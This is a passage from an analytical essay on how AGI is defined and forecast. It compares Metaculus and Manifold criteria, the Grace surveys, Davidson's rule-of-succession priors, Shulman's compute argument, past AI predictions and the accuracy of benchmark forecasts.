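- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

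The text describes all this as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below its 75th percentile. It also originally required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped that limit, which was sensible because outsiders couldn't have checked it.

The system has to be "unified", so that it can, for instance, explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe the game while playing. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs, but not a single network trained on exactly these four tasks, and such a network might not be good at much else.

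Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a prediction market, sets out the criteria for "general AI" without the "weakly". Again one system must do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions that favour people;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, with suitable robotic equipment;
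- score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

This four-part test is too strict for someone who cares about office work, because an AI could do every desk job and still fail to build the car. It is also too lax, because it includes no long projects or original research, so a system could pass it without being able to keep a job.

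### The same systems under each definition

Take o1 and o3 as the best systems of December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra and its successors as the best of December 2026. The verdicts come out like this:

| Definition | December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | Met |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not met | Arguable; nobody has tested most cognitive tasks |
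| 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met, as even GPT-5 later scored 57% | Not shown; the last published score above is GPT-5's |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | SAT met, Winograd close; Turing test and game not shown | Game not shown; Turing test disputed |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Not met; no robotic assembly | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Not shown |
| Nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost | Not met | Not met |

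The answers in the first and last rows are the same in both years, despite two years of very fast progress. So people who use the lowest threshold can make their case without the achievements of 2026, and people who use the highest can accept all of those achievements without changing their minds. Progress could have changed the answer in the rows between them, but most of those rows have no result because nobody has run the test.

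The charter is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how reliable an autonomous system must be. According to Huxiu, Astra can handle 12-hour tasks by itself with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. An employer who can easily check and redo the work might accept a 50% success rate, but few patients would accept it for surgery.

Huxiu also argues that the ongoing dispute is evidence that AI hasn't crossed the threshold, because crossing it would have ended the dispute. This argument is weak because people have different thresholds in mind.

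The weak Metaculus question shows how messy even exact criteria can be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a forum post, predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the question's four criteria, because it is the only one where somebody is trying to make the system fail. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

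This count is generous. GPT-4.5 fooled people in five-minute conversations, which may not satisfy a well-informed Loebner judge. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd questions, but much lower on the harder set that Metaculus suggests. The three results came from three different models, though a 2026 model can presumably do whatever its predecessors did.

### Why the dates hardly moved

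In December 2024 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, and on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* it was 1 January 2032. Later readings went in both directions:

| When read | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
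| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Over the whole period, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, while the date for general AI moved fourteen months earlier. Both forecasts were very uncertain throughout. In the latest reading, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

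It looks odd that the easier milestone receded while models improved so much. One explanation is that the question needs a public demonstration (or a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria). The date therefore depends on when somebody bothers to test the system as well as on when the system becomes able to pass:

date = the latest, over all four criteria, of (date of ability + delay before somebody shows it)

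Suppose a model could have explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* at the start of 2026, but nobody tries until the autumn of 2027. The milestone then falls in the autumn of 2027, even if the model met every other requirement years earlier. Companies have little commercial reason to test their models on a 1980s game, so the delay could be long. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the "unified system" rule as the reasons for betting against it.

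The models haven't been tested on this criterion, and they might fail it as easily as meet it. Astra was good at learning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games don't require a jump at exactly the right moment.

The delay might also matter less than the formula suggests, because the rules date the milestone from the first public description of the winning system "and its capabilities", not from the vote that approves it. If a test in 2028 showed that a 2026 model qualified, the judges might have to decide whether the 2026 description was full enough.

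The other explanation is that some forecasters aren't answering the question as written. The harder question's median moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, although the news that winter was about reasoning models, not robots that build model cars. Some forecasters may have expected better reasoning to lead soon to better robots. But others were probably predicting when AI will be about as capable as a person, and o3 had changed their view.

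Forecasters who answer the letter of the question will push the date back each year that nobody plays the game, and those who answer its spirit will bring it forward when a good model comes out. The median mixes the two groups, so its movement doesn't show which group changed its mind. The number of forecasters on the harder question also grew from about 1,400 to 1,900, so new forecasters may account for some of the movement. The nine-month slip therefore doesn't establish that AI progressed more slowly than people expected.

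### Two milestones 69 years apart

Wording can have a much larger effect than this. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when the same is true of every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

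| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Yet Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that it was more than sixty years later.

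They don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. The people asked about occupations had first considered when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. And only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

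The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the participants gave the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, and the other half gave the year for a fixed probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence arriving within 34 years, and the second group's within 17 years.

In January 2024, the same survey could be cited to show that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of machines outdoing people at everything within three years, or that they didn't expect full automation until the next century. The forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task had also moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, which suggests that few of the researchers had a firm view. The survey is therefore weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, though it is decent evidence that researchers took it seriously.

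### Polls with no definition

Every month in 2024, a user of the prediction market Manifold ran a poll asking whether weak AGI already existed. The user didn't define AGI, and explained only that a "weak" system needn't be able to handle physical objects. When Manifold opened a related market, a third of respondents were saying yes, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. In Manifold's *What will happen in December 2024?*, traders gave a 33% chance that the December poll would produce the first majority, so no earlier poll had produced one.

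Questions with written definitions of AGI got very different answers on the same site. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3% in May 2026. Its definition requires a system that can theoretically perform any intellectual task a human can, which is far more than many people mean by weak AGI.

Polls like these measure how people use the term "AGI", so the share of yes answers can rise because AI improves or because people get used to calling chatbots AGI. Even among people who liked AI enough to bet on it, only a minority thought at the end of 2024 that AGI had been achieved. That minority was a third of the respondents, which counts against the claim that nobody serious thought AGI existed by then.

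### GPT-6 Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded to the announcements of September 2026 by comparing Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found that no test is generally accepted. Some are about conversation or originality, and others are practical. For example, Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people do for a living.

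The Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. A system passes the Lovelace test if it produces something its designers can't explain from the way they designed it. That was a demanding standard for hand-written programs, but developers can rarely explain a neural network's particular outputs, so an LLM might pass even with mediocre work.

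The Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems, because a company can then appear to have AGI when no single model comes close. An internal model more capable than Astra found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The Metaculus questions require a unified system for the same reason.

Passing one test wouldn't establish that a model is AGI. ARC Prize told Information Age that it considered Astra meaningful progress but wasn't claiming the model was AGI. Walsh added that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

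A list of varied tasks avoids some of this trouble. In their bet, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and treated success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then switched to a stricter standard, the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

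The order of events doesn't support the charge that Marcus moved the goalposts, because he made the bet in 2024 and signed the definition in 2025. But Forrester is right about the bet's difficulty. One of the tasks is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, which almost no well-educated adult could make, so a system could satisfy the definition and still fail that part of the bet.

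## What base rates say about claims that AGI is near

Suppose someone predicted at the end of 2024 that AGI, by a definition they specified, would exist by the end of 2029. Before looking at any model, you can ask how often predictions like that come true.

The base rate for a claim that AGI is near varies widely with the reference class, and three classes fit the claim. One is years of AI research, and none of the 68 since the field began at Dartmouth College in 1956 had produced AGI. Another is dated forecasts of human-level AI by famous researchers, which have a very poor record. The third is technologies in which rich companies were investing heavily, many of which do arrive.

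### The rule of succession

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to start from years of research. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is a high threshold, which the systems of December 2026 still don't meet.

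Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

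For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Let 1/k be the chance of success in the first year. This amounts to starting with k imaginary years, one of which succeeded, so Laplace's own rule has k = 2. After n real failures the record contains k + n years and still only one success. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(k + n), and the chance of failure is (k + n − 1)/(k + n). The chance that the next m years all fail is a product of m such fractions:

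(k+n−1)/(k+n) × (k+n)/(k+n+1) × … × (k+n+m−2)/(k+n+m−1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of success within m years is

P = 1 − (k+n−1)/(k+n+m−1)

At the end of 2024, n was 68. For the next ten years, k = 2 gives 1 − 69/79, or about 13%, and k = 300 gives 1 − 367/377, or about 3%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

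| First-year chance | Within ten years, seen from 1956 | Within five years, seen from the end of 2024 | Within ten years, seen from the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 7% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

### Why Davidson preferred small first-year chances

The main reason to distrust Laplace's version is the 91% in the top row, which implies that a reasonable person in 1956 should have been almost sure of AGI by 1966. Davidson doubted that even the optimists at Dartmouth believed this, in a reply to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about his work. He could think of hardly any cases of so little effort producing such a large change.

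Laplace's version also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing a plausible chance for a longer period, such as 10% over the first twenty years, and then working out what chance per trial would produce it.

He used four reference classes to decide what was plausible:

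| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than one to arrive within ten years | Below 1/100 |
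| Developments that transform work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | How often mathematicians settled them | About 1/170 |

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He thought the first class in the table was the most relevant and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He described all four arguments as fairly weak, partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, an omission he tried to allow for. He also admitted that knowing AGI hadn't arrived by 2020 might have made his range too low.

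Decades of failure should barely change the forecast of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries. If the first-year chance was 1/2, 68 years without AGI reduce the yearly chance to 1/70, but if it was 1/300, they reduce it only to 1/368. So anyone who gives AGI a tiny chance in the next ten years needs a reason besides "they have been promising this since the 1950s". In this framework, the tiny chance comes mostly from a belief about how hard the problem was before anybody had tried to solve it.

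Davidson gave an example of the same effect. Suppose you had started with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's version. Because Laplace's version made AGI so likely in the early years, AGI's failure to appear would have raised your belief in impossibility above 90% by 2020 and left a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Lowering the first-year chance from 1/2 to 1/100 raises that forecast to 6.3%, even though the starting point is more pessimistic.

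Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) uses diagrams to present the method as a series of trials that either succeed or fail. A commenter on the forum copy objected that the method is useless because a "first trial" of AGI isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. This is fair as a description of research, since a year of work on AI isn't a random draw. But Davidson also simulated models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple rule's, provided that both started with the same chance of AGI in the first century.

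A worse limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, the probability that Laplace's rule gives for AGI in the following ten years falls from 12.7% to 12.3% because two more years have passed without it, regardless of what developers achieved in that time.

### Trials counted in researchers and computing power

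Besides counting each year as a trial, Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. If these inputs grow quickly, a calendar year contains more trials.

Davidson preferred an estimate of about 11% a year for the growth of AI research, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Computing power grew much faster. AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) discusses Sevilla's finding that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it had doubled every two years, each year would have contained about 35 increases of 1%. Fourfold annual growth gives about 139, so one year counts for as much as four years at the slower rate.

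Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he measured AI development by calendar years, 8% by researchers and 15% by computing power. After combining these and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He said the 8% would drop to about 4% if AGI hadn't appeared by the end of 2028.

Davidson's computing estimate depended on how much companies would spend. He gave slightly more weight to a cautious assumption, that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, than to an aggressive one, that it would cost $100 billion. Four years later, Todd treated a $10 billion run as affordable. So if computing power is the right thing to count, Davidson's cautious assumption was much too low, and the right number for the end of 2024 was nearer the top of his range.

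Similar counting can also support a longer wait. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that big new capabilities had arrived about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in computing power. Complex games came first, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. If AGI needed three more such capabilities, the first rate would imply a wait of nine years. The second would imply about fifteen years if computing power grew fourfold each year, and developers may not be able to afford that growth for so long. Demski counted changes in training method instead and found two in two years. These counts are compatible, but using either requires deciding which kind of advance AGI depends on.

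### Shulman's argument from inputs

The researcher Carl Shulman made the best-known argument for treating the 2020s as special. He set it out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Building AGI takes some unknown amount of computing power. It is surely more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, and surely less than it would take to rerun evolution by brute force.
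2. Without better information, you should spread your belief about the amount fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in between.
3. The computing power behind the largest AI systems has grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, and the rest came in the thirteen years after it.
4. Over the following ten years or so, the scale-up would cover about half of the orders of magnitude that remained. You should therefore put about half of your belief on AGI arriving during that period, assuming that it is possible at all.

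The conclusion depends on the top of the range. Growth of four to five times a year for ten years comes to six or seven orders of magnitude, which is half of the remaining distance only if that distance is 12 to 14 orders. Davidson used an estimate that evolution took 10^41 operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so the gap is more than 17 orders, and ten years of growth covers 35–40% of it. Shulman argues that the gap is smaller because engineers needn't copy evolution's waste. Evolution produces the same fatal mutations again and again, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a useful direction.

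He also adjusted the even spread to fit the evidence. He said that in 2005 he would have lowered his probability for the next five or ten years because nothing looked close to AGI. By 2023, the progress of LLMs was a reason to raise it.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen accepted this argument only if developers were scaling up everything that AGI needs. He thought the supply of original thinkers was lagging. Many of the new researchers, he argued, thought alike and spent their time enlarging or varying existing ideas, and hiring more people barely speeds up work in which one insight depends on another.

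If he is right, Shulman's number is an upper limit. If there is a 50% chance of enough computing power within ten years but only a 10% chance of the necessary ideas, the chance of having both can't exceed 10%. Shulman's partial answer is that people in this field learn an enormous amount from experiments, so more computing power also leads to more ideas. Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how far it does so.

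The inputs argument gives a good reason to think that AGI was more likely in any one year of the 2020s than in any one year of the 1970s. It is much less useful for choosing between a probability of 10% and one of 50%.

### Claims that AI was nearly there

People who doubt that AGI is near often prefer another reference class, the earlier occasions on which somebody prominent thought that machines were about to match people at something large. Here are six of the best-known:

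| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They couldn't in 1985, or in 2024 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away | No such machine existed in 1978 |
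| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Ten years of work would produce computers that reason and converse | The project missed its main goals, and the boom in expert systems ended in the meantime |
| IBM, after 2011 | Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would transform medicine | A Texas cancer centre shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of the health business in 2022 |
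| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years | They provided almost none in 2021, though driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in a few American cities by 2024 |

(Minsky's words come from an interview in *Life* magazine, and he later said that it had misquoted him. Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.)

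None of the six claims came true. Laplace's rule gives the next such claim a 1/8 chance of coming true, but six cases are too few to estimate this precisely. Even if every such claim had a one in five chance of coming true, six failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time.

The cases also aren't very alike. Only Simon's second claim and Minsky's were about anything like AGI. Watson and the self-driving cars were single products, announced by companies with something to sell, as OpenAI and Anthropic also had in 2024. A longer list would include De Freitas's "game over" and Conjecture's six months per obstacle, but Conjecture's five-year period doesn't end until February 2028.

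The record gives more reason to doubt the predicted dates than to doubt that AGI will arrive, because several of the past claims were late rather than permanently wrong. Chess took forty years instead of the predicted ten. If a 2024 forecast of AGI within five years slipped by the same factor, AGI would arrive around 2044, still far earlier than many sceptics expect.

### Claims that AI could not do something

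Someone who expects AGI soon can draw up a list as well:

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, not just a chess program | Deep Blue, 1997 |
| The astrophysicist Piet Hut, 1997 | It might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016 |
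| The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004 | It was hard to imagine finding the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic | By 2010, Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person at the wheel |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No LLM would learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | GPT-4, 2023 |

Self-driving cars appear in both tables. Levy and Murnane thought the problem was nearly hopeless a few years before cars were driving themselves on public roads, and Zimmer thought it was nearly solved several years before any car could take over his business. One explanation is that Levy and Murnane were discussing a particular skill, while Zimmer was discussing a whole service, which has to work in the rain, at night and around roadworks. The other cases mostly fit this pattern, with particular skills tending to arrive sooner than doubters expected and broad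 competence later than enthusiasts expected.

AGI means broad competence, so this seems to favour the sceptics. But an LLM picks up many skills from a single training process, which none of the older systems did. The dispute is over whether it still belongs in the same class as Deep Blue and Watson, and the tables can't settle that.

Neither table is a fair sample. People repeat failed promises because they are embarrassing and failed denials because they are funny, but hardly anyone repeats a dull forecast that turned out to be about right. Also, a claim that AI will *never* do something can be refuted but not confirmed, so a list of settled denials will consist entirely of mistakes.

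Until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast whose date has passed must have failed. That would be true a year before AGI and also 200 years before it, so a perfect record of failure is much weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it seems. A fairer count would include every claim made at a certain time, collected before anyone knew the outcomes, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments do.

### Estimates that multiply many steps

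Instead of asking how often such claims come true, a forecaster can list everything that has to happen first. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, using the contest's definition of AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

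| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| The work of one human equivalent costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the effort | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
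| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

The result is low partly because of how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined AGI. They stressed that an expensive superhuman AGI wouldn't count, nor would a cheap one with uneven abilities. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether something most people would call AGI was near.

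A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, objected that the essay made AGI depend on too many separate things. The commenter compared this to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average at 1/2^5, or about 3%, because each of the five has to be above its own average. The right answer is 50%, since a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Likewise, algorithms much better than the brain's would make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needs.

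Steps that share a cause create a similar problem. Five independent steps that each have a 50% chance will all succeed about 3% of the time, but if a single cause decides all five, they will all succeed 50% of the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each number was already conditional on the steps before it, and that their unconditional numbers would have been far lower for some steps. That is the correct way to multiply, and it answers the charge that they had assumed independence, but it doesn't show that they adjusted the numbers enough for the earlier steps. It is hard to imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened, and people who try tend to keep thinking about the world they live in. Another critic gave war as an example. The 70% was mostly about an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips came from, but Taiwan would probably matter less if chip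 production had already grown massively.

That critic also noticed that the list contains five things that could derail progress and nothing that could speed it up. The critic added an international race, an early AGI that does useful science, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of rescuing an effort that was otherwise off course raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raised it to about 3%. The authors called including them very reasonable. Omissions can easily change an estimate as low as 0.4%, because almost any route to AGI left off the list will be more likely than that.

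They had better answers on other points. When the commenter said that a developer can train thousands of copies at once, one author replied that this works for Go, where a computer can simulate the game and score it, but that self-driving companies still had to send out fleets of real cars. The author couldn't picture a program becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practicing on huge numbers of children at once. One of the pair had also correctly forecast in 2016 that self-driving cars would miss their 2021 target.

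In Davidson's report, treating AGI as a list of independent achievements surprisingly raised the chance of reaching it by 2036. He adjusted the numbers so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research stayed the same. With a first-year chance of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A long list makes early success almost impossible, so more of the probability falls in later years. The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is so low because they also believed that most of the steps were still to come.

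A forum user called srhoades10 entered the same contest in March 2023 with *2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, an essay on the odds of AGI by 2043. It starts from a "base rate" of 24.8%, which isn't a frequency of anything. It is a weighted average of four earlier forecasts, which the author converted to 2043 by assuming that the probability builds up evenly from year to year:

0.4 × 21.9% + 0.2 × 58.3% + 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 8.2% = 24.8%

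The 8.2% comes from Davidson. The author then gives a probability and a weight to each of 28 scenarios, from robots that cut hair to the outsourcing of work to poorer countries, which together produce a middle estimate of 10.2%. The final estimate, about 14%, gives a quarter of the weight to the base rate and three quarters to the scenarios. Reversing those weights would give about 21%, and the method doesn't determine which weighting is right.

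Some of the scenarios also involve multiplying probabilities. One requires ten narrow AI systems to get agreed measures of performance, with a 95% chance for each of seven digital systems and 60% for each of three physical ones. The product is 15%. If success with one of the physical systems guaranteed success with the other two, the figure would be about 42%.

Neither essay is among the six winners listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), though the judges were looking for new considerations rather than the most accurate estimate.

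### How evidence moves a low starting probability

A base rate is only where you begin. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose you start with a 5% probability that AGI is a few years away, which is odds of 1 to 19. You then see something that is five times likelier if the claim is true. The odds become 5 to 19, or 21%. If it is fifty times likelier, they become 50 to 19, or 72%. Two of the earlier results of the rule of succession can serve as starting points in the same way:

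| Starting probability | After evidence five times likelier | After evidence fifty times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (k = 300) | 12% | 58% |
| 5% | 21% | 72% |
| 13% (k = 2) | 42% | 88% |

A low base rate means the claim that AGI is near needs stronger evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim. Most of the remaining argument is about the multiplier, which is how much a piece of evidence should raise the odds. For o3's result on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, the multiplier depends on how likely the result was if AGI was near, compared with how likely it was if AGI was still thirty years away. People tend to forget the second probability. Deep Blue and Watson both achieved astonishing results years or decades before anything like AGI existed, so such results must be fairly common even when AGI is far off, and a single one deserves only a small multiplier.

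A long run of high scores on very different tasks deserves a larger multiplier, but it is easy to set that multiplier too high. Two independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by five would together multiply them by 25, raising a probability of 5% to 57%. But if both are benchmarks that reward the same skill, and the same training improved that skill, the second adds almost nothing to the first. Multiplying the odds separately for ten such scores repeats the mistake that critics found in the ten-step estimate, except that it makes the probability too high instead of too low.

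### Which reading the base rates test

All of this is relevant to the nearness reading, which is a forecast and can be compared with the record of past forecasts. There is less of a record for the ideas reading. Self-driving cars are one relevant case, but nobody has compiled a proper list.

Base rates have almost no bearing on the claim that AGI had already been achieved by 2024, because that claim is about existing systems, which anyone could test directly instead of estimating from past frequencies. People who looked at GPT-4 or o1 and still disagreed mostly had different definitions of AGI in mind, and base rates can't settle which definition to use. The rule of succession can't help either, because setting n = 68 assumes that every year up to 2024 ended without AGI, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig deny.

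## How forecasts made by 2024 have turned out

Most forecasts about test scores made by 2024 turned out too low. Forecasts about jobs were often too high, and most forecasts about AGI itself are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Some 60 to 70 people on the site Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI would have reached by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MMLU. Another was MATH, a set of competition problems of which the best model could then solve 6.9%. The first year went like this:

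| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt had been surprised that the group expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025, but AI reached 50% in 2022. A second team, which Steinhardt chose for its good record, had given only about a one in four chance of a score that high by 2026.

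Some of this was luck. The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model, and appeared on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The next year's forecasts were closer. Steinhardt made personal forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023, and both results fell well within his expected range. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast was 76.3%, slightly too high compared with the result of 69.6%. Hypermind's forecasters were still too low on MMLU, with a median of about 72.5% when GPT-4 scored 86.4%. It seems people could forecast these scores fairly well once they had taken the first surprise seriously, but many didn't.

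### Superforecasters against AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields, argued with one another in teams and then gave probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four were about AI tests, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

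| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI progress, the superforecasters much more so. On the climate questions, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about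 equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend.

### What researchers expected

Katja Grace's surveys asked AI researchers to predict dates for particular milestones as well as for human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded 32 of these milestones in 2023, though he admitted that it was often hard to say exactly when AI had reached one. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Six milestones came earlier than their median date and six came later (or were overdue), with only one miss outside their 90% interval. They correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write a decent high-school history essay.

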